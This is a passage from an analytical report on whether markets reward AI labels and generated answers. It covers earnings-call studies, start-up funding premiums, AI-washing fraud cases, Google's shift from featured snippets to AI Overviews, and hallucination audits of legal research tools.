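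The table adds up Li's estimates for longer periods, adjusted for company size and finances. The last column covers companies that had no AI staff in the following four quarters.

| Period | Gain from talk, companies with AI staff | Gain from talk, companies without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | +0.25 points | +0.13 points |
| 180 days | +0.87 | −0.01 |
| 270 days | +1.47 | −0.57 |
| 360 days | +1.39 | −1.16 |

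The difference between the columns is statistically significant only at 270 and 360 days, and only with the adjustments. The delay makes sense because nobody could know on the day of the call whether the company would have AI staff a year later. But Li's table dates the talk one quarter before the return. If that means the previous earnings call rather than the quarter under discussion, even the three-day gain is not an immediate reaction.

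The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. In the 2025 paper, one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with a gain of about 25 percentage points after 360 days, which is hard to believe as the effect of hiring alone. On Li's poster, the corresponding gain is 9.3% after twelve months, while the gains from talking about AI turn into a 1.9% loss within a year. Companies may also hire AI staff when their business is already going well, in which case the hiring did not cause the gain.

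Even so, the initial reward for AI talk is tiny compared with the 74% gain that followed a change to a dotcom name. A name change is a bigger step than a few more sentences in a call, so the two are not equivalent. But investors in established companies do not seem to have overreacted to AI talk as investors did to dotcom names.

Specialist investors were harder to impress with talk about AI. Li identified 98 funds that, according to their prospectuses, invest in AI companies. The average company in the sample had 0.83 of these funds among its shareholders. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff was associated with about 0.28 more funds, and the same increase in talk with 0.05 more. For companies with no AI staff in the following year, the figure for talk was 0.06 lower, which cancelled the gain. Specialists therefore seem to have ignored talk without AI staff behind it rather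 than penalized it. Across all funds, the reduction was similar in proportion but statistically weaker.

### Who talks, and when

Talk about AI increased everywhere after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) counted more than five times as many sentences about AI in earnings calls as before the release. If managers were partly trying to lift the share price, talk about AI should have increased most where they had the most to gain from a higher price.

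Li tested this by calculating how much each chief executive's wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. Companies in the top fifth on this measure increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies in the bottom fifth. Their AI staff grew by only 0.04 standard deviations more, which is not statistically significant after adjusting for size and finances. The two groups had not diverged in the year before ChatGPT. Chief executives whose wealth depends most on the share price tend to run bigger companies, which may have had more AI projects to talk about, but more projects should also have meant more hiring.

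Li's poster adds a test based on timing. In earnings calls within a week of a sale of new shares, managers talked much more about AI, but AI staff did not increase. The market also rewarded this talk about seven times as much as it did at other times. The timing fits the idea that firms talk about AI to impress investors, but a company may also be selling shares to pay for AI projects and naturally describe them to the people it is asking for money. Later hiring would help distinguish these explanations. The poster counts 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022, mostly in manufacturing, in which a company talked about AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years.

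### Do AI start-ups get more money?

Start-ups publish far less information than listed companies, so an AI label could matter more to their investors. AI firms' share of the world's venture capital rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). In the United States, very large deals, mostly in AI, accounted for 87.5% of venture dollars in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported by Fortune (2026).

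Some AI firms need a lot of money, so these totals do not show that investors overpay for AI. Firms in computing infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion of the $258.7 billion that went to AI in 2025. A premium exists only if investors pay more for an AI firm than for a comparable firm without AI, and the available comparisons give conflicting results.

The oldest evidence is a 2019 survey of European start-ups by the venture investor MMC Ventures, which the business school HEC Paris summarised. Fenwick, a law firm that advises start-ups, published *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025). Carta's *State of Private Markets* reviews 2025 using records from the company's software, which start-ups use to track who owns their shares. Sudarmaji (2026) analysed 2,850 start-ups in *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* and found no funding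 premium for AI start-ups.

| Source | What it compares | Result for AI firms | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEC Paris, on the 2019 survey | Funding | 15–50% more | Only that both groups are technology firms |
| Fenwick, third quarter of 2025 | Valuation relative to revenue | 20 times, against 8 times | Revenue |
| Carta, 2025 | Median valuation | 38% higher at Series A, 193% higher at Series E and later | Funding stage |
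| Sudarmaji | Size of the latest funding round | No significant difference | Headcount, founding year, industry, market size |

(Start-ups raise money in rounds. Series A usually comes after a first "seed" round, and firms that reach Series E are large.)

A gap like Fenwick's can appear even if investors ignore the AI label. Suppose they pay 40 times revenue for any firm whose sales tripled last year and 8 times for any other. If three in eight AI firms tripled their sales and no other firms did, AI firms would be valued at 20 times revenue on average and other firms at 8 times. Investors would be paying for growth, which was more common among AI firms. Fenwick attributes part of the gap to AI's larger presence in deals of $100 million or more. It also found that the AI premium at Series A had shrunk in most sectors since 2024.

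Carta's comparison avoids two of these problems. It compares firms at the same stage and uses medians, which a few enormous deals can't move much. AI firms still had higher valuations at every stage from Series A onward, so the premium is probably real. But the comparison does not adjust for growth, so the premium could reflect faster sales growth, higher hopes or the AI label.

Sudarmaji's controls could hide a premium. If the AI label helps a start-up raise money and the start-up spends it on staff, adjusting for headcount removes part of the label's effect. The study also excluded extreme values, which may have removed the deals that widen Fenwick's gap. Missing figures were replaced with industry medians, which would make AI and other firms look more alike if any of those figures were funding amounts. The outcome also differs from Fenwick's, because an AI firm can raise the same sum as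 another firm while giving up less ownership.

The data are a bigger problem. They come from an unnamed collection on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Its start-ups are spread almost evenly across stages, from the earliest to stock-market listing, although in reality many fail or are sold along the way. The AI and machine learning industry received 6.4% of the funding, less than social media or gaming. The study reports 1,156 AI start-ups, but the groups in its table of stages add up to 924. Finding no premium in data like these is very weak evidence that none exists.

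### People sold as software

Start-ups are often wrongly labelled as AI companies. MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies, and according to HEC Paris, only 1,580 fitted the definition. Barclays (2019), MMC's partner in the research, reported little evidence of AI in 40% of the start-ups examined. Many of the firms had not advertised themselves as AI companies, so the 40% figure is not the share that lied.

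*State of the Markets* (2026), from the start-up lender Silicon Valley Bank, more directly accuses two in five "AI" companies of AI washing, which it describes as promoting AI capability without having "true AI technology". The similarity to the 2019 figure is probably a coincidence. Whether a firm that adds a chat window to a rented model counts as AI washing might depend on how strictly the bank applies the phrase "true AI technology".

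In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the Justice Department, the app was marketed as a "universal shopping cart" that would complete purchases from any online shop, and Saniger allegedly told investors that AI did this. Prosecutors say that Nate raised more than $40 million from venture capital firms while relying on contract workers overseas to process the purchases by hand (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The workers were in the Philippines and Romania, according to Morris (2025). The app's true automation rate was "effectively zero", according to the indictment, as quoted in Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*.

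These are allegations, and no plea, trial or verdict appears to have become public by early December 2026. If they are true, investors paid for automation that did not exist. The case is weak evidence of whether they would have preferred an opaque design to a checkable one. A program that fills in order forms by following written rules would also have done what was promised, and investors might have been just as happy with it.

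Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, it settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. According to the SEC's order, Presto claimed that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but workers had to step in for the vast majority of orders that went through the version Presto had developed itself. The order also found that Presto had not told investors that the speech recognition in an earlier version belonged to another company. The SEC ordered Presto to stop such violations but did not fine it, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

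Having people correct a speech recogniser can be a sensible way to get orders right, but it costs more than full automation, so investors had a good reason to care how often it happened. Presto's claims also suggest that it expected investors to value the system less if they knew how much human work its reliability required. That is a form of market pressure toward impressive designs, although the labour cost alone might explain why Presto left the workers out of its claims.

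In an earlier case, the investment adviser Delphia agreed in March 2024 to pay $225,000. The SEC found that the firm had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that would improve its investment decisions, but had not built that capability. Like Presto, Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings, and both cases are closed.

Regulators pick cases where they can prove a statement was false, so these three cases don't show how common the practice is. This selection also leaves out firms with a real LLM that works worse than the rules it replaced, because those firms can truthfully say they use AI.

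### The label and the architecture

Most of this evidence concerns whether investors reward AI in general. None of these studies measures whether they prefer opaque designs to checkable ones. Li's list of AI terms includes "machine learning", which can describe a short scoring formula as well as an LLM. A bank that hired analysts to build an interpretable model could therefore score highly on both talk and action. Sudarmaji's keywords have the same problem.

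Among newer sources, Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) lists first-quarter valuations separately for firms without AI, firms that apply AI and firms that develop the underlying large models. The distinction matters because the highest prices may belong to firms that never have to choose between rules and an LLM. In *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, Walker looked at 1,346 seed rounds in the United States and found that valuations were far higher in AI infrastructure than in any other sector. Many firms in that sector build new models or specialised tools for developers. Walker advises founders in other sectors to ignore the headline valuations. A start-up that sells refund software to airlines is not an AI infrastructure firm, and its investors may pay little or nothing extra for an LLM.

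A direct test would compare firms that sell the same service to the same kind of customer, where some firms quote passages or apply written rules and others generate their answers. If the two groups had similar growth, costs and error rates, but investors still paid more for the firms that generate answers, that would be good evidence that investors prefer the opaque design. Researchers could also compare how a listed company's share price moves after it announces a generative product and after it announces a rule-based one for the same task.

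Investors who see through empty talk about AI can still back less accurate products. The funds that discounted such talk in Li's study favoured companies with AI staff, but the number of AI staff doesn't measure how often a product is wrong. A company that hired fifty engineers to replace an accurate set of rules with a less accurate LLM would have looked serious about investing in AI.

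## Google Search moves from quoted passages to generated answers

Google has answered the same questions with both kinds of design, sometimes on the same page. Since 2014 it has answered some searches with a featured snippet, a passage copied from one web page. In May 2024 it began showing the American public AI Overviews, short texts that a generative model composes from several pages. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has to explain its results to investors every quarter, so there is a public record of how it justified the change.

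### A copied passage and a composed answer

For a featured snippet, Google's software ranks web pages for the query and picks a passage from one of them that seems to answer it. The passage appears in a box above the ordinary links, with the name of the page it came from. Outsiders can't see how the ranking works, but anyone can check the passage by following one link and reading the text around it.

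Snippets have gone badly wrong when they omitted important text around the quoted passage. In 2021 a search about what to do after a seizure returned a snippet that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The snippet came from the University of Utah's health service, which had listed these as things not to do, but the software had left out the heading. In 2017 the journalist Tom Scocca found a snippet that gave a cooking time of about five minutes for caramelised onions. It quoted an article in which Scocca had attacked recipes for making that false claim.

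An AI Overview is a form of RAG in which Google's LLM, Gemini, writes the answer and attaches links. To check it, a reader has to separate the answer into claims, work out which link is supposed to support each one, and open all the links. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that the overviews linked to about three sources each, while every snippet linked to one.

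Hu and colleagues found that when someone repeats a search, snippets stay stable but overviews are often reworded. Sometimes the facts they state change too, so one person's check may not help the next person, and a critic may be unable to reproduce an error.

### From a withheld chatbot to AI Mode

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a comparable model called LaMDA, but it had let only limited groups try it. CNBC reported in December that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research, had told staff that Google was being cautious because it had more to lose than a start-up if such a system gave false answers, since people trust Google's search results. A week or so later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

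Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement included an answer from Bard that said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

Some investors were probably selling because Google looked late, as well as because of the mistake. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and Google's presentation in Paris that morning had disappointed many viewers. Microsoft's demonstration also turned out to contain errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's financial report, but its shares did not fall nearly as much when these became public the following week. False answers seem to have hurt Google's share price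 more because the company already looked behind.

Bloomberg later reported that one Google employee had written in February that Bard was worse than useless and asked colleagues not to launch it. Google opened Bard to the public in March. This rare pre-launch evidence suggests that competition had changed how much error Google would accept. But it is one employee's opinion, not a measured error rate, and Google offered Bard as an experiment, separate from its search engine.

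Google began testing generated answers in search with volunteers in May 2023 and launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. Within days, users were sharing an overview that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, taken from an old Reddit joke, and another that advised eating a small rock every day, taken from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on 30 May that AI Overviews rarely invented things and usually went wrong because the system had misread a query or the web had little good information on the topic. Google had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from users' posts. Reid also wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in Google's own tests, but did not publish the tests.

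A snippet could have copied the advice about rocks just as easily, but a reader would have seen a single passage with its source beside it. An overview can make one weak source look like general knowledge. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tested this by publishing a blog post about winning an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed Germain first among technology journalists who had "gained notoriety for their prowess" at such events, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which reprints a New York Times article.

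After the embarrassment in 2024, Google repaired AI Overviews and kept expanding the feature. By mid-2025, it had reached more than 200 countries and over two billion monthly users. Google went further with AI Mode, which replaces the usual page of links with a generated answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025 and expanded worldwide that October. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and that Google had combined it with AI Overviews into "one seamless Search experience".

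### Was the older design more reliable?

The audit by Hu and colleagues provides the best comparison of the two designs. In April 2025 they sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, most taken from real searches and the rest reworded versions of such questions. An overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a snippet for 32.5%. For the 322 questions where both appeared, annotators judged whether the two answers agreed.

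The two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of pairs. Most of these inconsistencies were differences in numbers (18.7% of all pairs), such as how long baby acne lasts or when babies can start eating cereal. In another 11.8%, the answers differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound or what conditions they attached. Only 1.8%, about six pairs, contradicted each other outright. Inconsistency rose to 40.7% when the annotators compared only the sentences that Google highlights, which may be all a hurried reader sees.

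In one contradiction, the overview warned that feta cheese could be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. In another, the overview described lunch meat as generally safe but recommended heating it, while the snippet described it as unsafe.

The audit measured whether the answers agreed, not whether they were true. If every yes-or-no and numerical conflict was real, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, so the two features' error rates on these questions add up to at least 20%. But those errors could all be in the snippets or all in the overviews.

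The audit's other measures are also inconclusive. Annotators rated 96.6% of overviews highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of snippets. About 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets advised seeing a doctor. Among the most frequently cited websites, low-credibility ones such as shops and social media received 17% of the overviews' citations but only 9% of the snippets'. However, snippets drew more on business and shopping sites than ordinary search results did.

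Overviews answered far more questions than snippets did, which supports the view that Google switched because the new design is more useful. However, Google decides how often each feature appears, so the 32.5% is a poor measure of how many questions snippets could have answered. When Hu and colleagues tried 528 other questions on the same topics in September 2024, snippets appeared on more than 70% of the result pages. The two sets of questions differ, so this does not prove that Google cut back on snippets.

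Google also seems to filter its overviews. The audit found 157 that the software had generated and then hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.

No published study appears to have scored both features for accuracy on the same questions. Outsiders have not tested Reid's statement that the two were about equally accurate, and her statement concerned the models of May 2024. The claim that Google replaced a more reliable design with a less reliable one is therefore unproven. The evidence that the new answers are harder to check is much stronger.

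### More accurate and harder to check

In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis it had requested from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the factual test discussed earlier, to Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google upgraded the model behind its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 37% to 56%.

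Multiplying these figures shows what a reader would have met in each round.

| Result of a search | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links do not fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

After the upgrade, a reader who trusted only what the links confirmed could have used fewer answers, even though more of them were correct. Missing support also became a weaker sign of error. If we assume that the links never support a wrong answer, 68% of the unsupported answers were correct in October and 85% in February. Readers who check unsupported answers and keep finding them correct may reasonably stop checking, and then they will miss the remaining errors.

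Oumi's examples show how linked pages can fail to support an answer. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three linked pages did not mention the opening date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of him joining, but linked to the organisation's own list, which included him. Quoting the list would have avoided that error.

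It is unclear why support got worse. Gemini 3 may know more facts from its training and rely less on the pages Google retrieves. Those pages still seem to help a lot. Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own test, and Google said AI Overviews, which search first, were more accurate than the model alone.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes", and its spokesperson Ned Adriance pointed out that SimpleQA contains some incorrect answers and does not reflect what people search for. Both points are fair. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose the questions partly because at least one model had failed on them, and designed the test for models without internet access. Overviews are probably more accurate on ordinary searches than on these questions.

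For the same reason, the Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is shaky. It applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an overview and were as hard as the test questions. But these objections do not explain why support fell between the two rounds, which used the same questions.

A more serious problem is that another AI model, Oumi's own HallOumi, checked the answers. Suppose it misclassified 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Because most answers are correct, most of its mistakes would be correct answers marked as wrong, and a measured error rate of 9% would mean a true rate of only about 4.4%. The shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about would instead hide real errors.

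Errors of this sort could explain the rise in ungrounded answers only if the checker was stricter with the newer answers. That might happen if Gemini 3 wrote longer answers or paraphrased more, which would give the checker more to flag. People could test this by grading a few hundred answers from each round by hand. Oumi also has a commercial reason to find that AI answers need checking, because it builds models that check them.

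An accuracy score can also miss errors. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the baseball pitcher Dick Drago's correct age when he died but the wrong date of death. A test that checks only the age would count that answer as correct.

### What Alphabet told investors

On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* in October 2025, Pichai told investors that "AI is driving an expansionary moment for Search". Queries were growing faster than in the previous quarter, largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Mode had 75 million daily users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*.

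Revenue supported this account for the next three quarters. Search revenue had grown by 14.5% in the year to that quarter. Pichai reported in *Q4 earnings call* that growth had risen to 17%, and it reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews and that "they're coming back to Search more". In July 2026 growth was 17%, and Pichai reported that an AI Mode answer cost less to produce than at any time since the launch. The published remarks for July cover users, queries, clicks and costs, but give no figure for how often the answers are wrong.

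Search revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to the results Alphabet announced on 28 October. Revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), although Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, blamed the slowdown partly on "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). This means that a question put to AI Mode brings in less advertising money than an ordinary search. Schindler added that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. Google also extended advertising in AI Mode to more countries.

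Alphabet's filing shows that users clicked on 8% more advertisements than a year earlier and that each click cost advertisers 4% more (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these increases account for the 12% growth. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11%.

Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, cites a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 because AI takes up so much of the results page. Landymore also treats it as a bad sign that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Its share fell mostly because Google's cloud business doubled in a year. If the cloud business had grown by 12%, as search did, search would still have brought in about 56% of revenue.

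### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after the October results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public 22 years earlier, according to Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026). Shares in four in five large American companies rose that day, so the fall was specific to Alphabet (Associated Press, *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years*, Fortune, 2026).

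The table puts it beside three earlier days when news about AI and search moved the share price.

| Date | News | Change in Alphabet's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Bard's error becomes public; Google's presentation disappoints | −7.7% |
| 10 May 2023 | Google demonstrates generated answers in search | About +4% |
| 7 May 2025 | An Apple executive testifies that searches in its Safari browser have fallen as people turn to AI | More than −7% |
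| 29 October 2026 | Search revenue slows; AI Mode earns less per query | −12% |

Alphabet lost about $150 billion in market value in a day in 2025 after testimony suggested that users were leaving Google for rivals, though the testimony revealed no error by Google. The advice about glue and rocks in May 2024 caused no fall on that scale, even though those errors were in Google's main product and Bard's was in an advertisement. Investors seem to have worried much more about losing users than about wrong answers.

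Several pieces of news came out on each of these days. In May 2023 Google presented many other AI products alongside the new search page. In October 2026 Alphabet's profit also missed expectations, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on investments. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reports that the company spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. In *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, Miller (2026) puts the day's loss in market value at almost $500 billion and stresses investors' concern about this spending. Tom Davenport of Babson College told Marketplace that the fall was an overreaction, because Google has usually found ways to make money from new features.

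Cost savings are a poor explanation for Google's switch. In early 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with an LLM probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google has since cut that cost, but the design it was promoting cost more to run than ordinary search and, in AI Mode, earns less per query.

Usefulness is a better explanation for the move to generated answers. According to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, people use AI Mode in huge numbers, and their questions there are about three times as long as in traditional search. A quoted passage seldom answers a long question with several conditions. Growth in queries is weaker evidence of usefulness, because people also add queries when they search again to check a doubtful answer.

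Competition explains the timing best. Google had the technology before ChatGPT launched but held it back because of the risk of false answers, then announced a chatbot within ten weeks of that launch. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told Marketplace that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" and that "they have to because if they don't, somebody else will". This market pressure comes from users who might leave as well as from investors. Investors did not reward generated answers for their own sake, since Alphabet's worst day on the stock market came when more people than ever were using them.

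## Legal databases begin to write answers

Google's users get its answers free and seldom have much reason to check them, but lawyers pay for legal research, know how to check it, and face fines if they cite a case that doesn't exist. If any buyers could force sellers to put reliability ahead of fluency, lawyers should be able to.

### From search results to written answers

American lawyers have searched court opinions in online databases since the 1970s. Two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), have long dominated the business. In their older products, a lawyer types keywords joined by operators such as AND and OR, gets a list of matching opinions, and reads them. A citator then shows how later courts have treated each opinion. On Westlaw, a red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point.

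Lawyers can check what they find with a keyword search because the database shows them the court's own words and the later decisions that affect the case. But the search misses opinions that use different words for the same idea, and they still have to read the results and work out the answer.

In March 2023 the start-up Casetext launched CoCounsel, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought the company that August for $650 million. LexisNexis introduced Lexis+ AI in October. Thomson Reuters followed with Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in November and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. The publishers' new products all use RAG, so a lawyer can ask a question in ordinary English and get a written answer with links to the retrieved documents. Lawyers who distrust the written answers can still use keyword search and the citator, which both publishers kept.

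LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" in 2023, and Casetext wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

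The LexisNexis claim depends on a narrow definition of "hallucination" that covers only citations to cases that don't exist. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. That citation is hallucination-free under the narrow definition, but they point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be too.

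The citator doesn't reliably catch such errors either. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI described a legal test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that no court had overturned, and LexisNexis's own citator gave that case a positive symbol. The symbol was accurate for the case itself, but the answer relied on the case's description of an older decision that was no longer law.

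### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024 so that they could not later select the ones the products answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation materials. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

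The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct information without a citation. An accurate answer was both correct and properly cited. Another grader independently re-graded 48 answers and reached the same verdict on 85% of them.

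| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to legal documents. But Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate low mostly by not answering questions. When it gave a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool.

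Whether quoting would have been safer depends partly on what caused the errors. In 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, the researchers found a reasoning error, often even though the software had retrieved relevant documents. One answer said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the opinion was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Quoting the passage would have avoided that error, though a hurried reader might still have misread it. With Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval (47%), which would do just as much harm to a system that only quotes.

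Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the percentages don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. They also didn't have lawyers answer the same questions with keyword search and a citator, so the study can't show that the older product was more reliable.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the paper, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that this was the wrong product for many of the questions, because it draws on guides by the company's own lawyers, not the full collection of court opinions. Thomson Reuters then granted access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the Practical Law tool.

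According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate, but it did not publish the tests. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said that "our promise is not perfection", while still promising hallucination-free links. LexisNexis has since launched a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. The percentages therefore describe the products the companies were selling in early 2024, when they made their boldest claims.

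### A public comparison without the market leaders

In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published its *VLAIR* report on legal research, which compared AI products with practising lawyers. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July, as did the lawyers, who could use any research tool that did not involve generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

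The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, while the lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawSites. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, and the software took seconds or minutes. The specialist products also cited better sources than ChatGPT, averaging 76% against 70%.

This is the closest available comparison between lawyers doing their own research and software writing the answers, and the software scored higher. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the lawyers received fewer zeros than the software and lost many of their points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to ask them for more.

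The comparison also lacked the products most lawyers use. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites they had not opted in, but did not say why. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI let any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform.

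Artificial Lawyer offers explanations other than poor quality for a product's absence. A famous brand has more to lose than a start-up from finishing even one point behind, and some vendors complain that results are out of date by the time a report appears. It would therefore be too harsh for buyers to follow the theory of unravelling and assume that the absent products were worse.

Still, Thomson Reuters does not avoid all tests. It entered CoCounsel in four of the seven tasks in an earlier Vals AI report, and CoCounsel beat the lawyers in all four, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Thomson Reuters then cited the study in a marketing piece, *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the earlier report except legal research, which Vals AI postponed, and was then missing from the legal research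 report too. The absences suggest that neither leader expected to lose many customers by staying out, but they are little evidence of how good the products were.

### What later tests found

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), published by Stanford researchers in March, reports a test of both leaders' tools for surveying the laws of all fifty states. Westlaw had advertised its tool as a way to "save hours or even days". The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from tables that government attorneys spend six months compiling.

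Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, reporting 596 laws that were not in the attorneys' tables. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that were in the tables, and 12 of its 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, was right 83% of the time. It also uses an LLM, but it cites a specific provision for each "yes", so the researchers could check its apparent mistakes. Of 181 laws that it seemed to have invented, 135 were real laws the attorneys had missed, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not correct the two commercial scores this way, so 83% is the fairer comparison. They also had to shorten their instructions for Westlaw's tool, which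 accepted only 300 characters.

Even so, the result fits the earlier model of two competing firms, in which the reliable version costs more to run and makes users wait. STARA needed about 50 minutes to answer one question for all fifty states, while the publishers advertised answers in minutes. A buyer watching a demonstration would notice the wait long before the missing laws.

The survey tools are a small part of what the publishers sell. No outside group appears to have published a 2026 test of either leader's main research assistant, although Thomson Reuters has released its own results. In July, *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) described the company's new model as competitive with the strongest models on the market. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) introduced CoCoBench, a test in which experienced attorneys review the output as if it were real work.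 The company warned in its announcement that an answer can cite a real authority that does not support the point. Magesh and colleagues had counted this as one of two kinds of hallucination, but the promise of "hallucination-free" links did not cover it.

### What investors heard

Thomson Reuters told investors in May 2023 that it would spend about $100 million a year on AI. By late 2025, it reported that about a quarter of its contract value came from products that include generative AI. That measure rises whenever the company adds an AI feature to an existing subscription, whether or not the feature is accurate. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, reported that underlying revenue growth in its legal division rose from 6% in 2023 to 7% in 2024 and 9% in the first half of 2025, and named its AI tools among the reasons.

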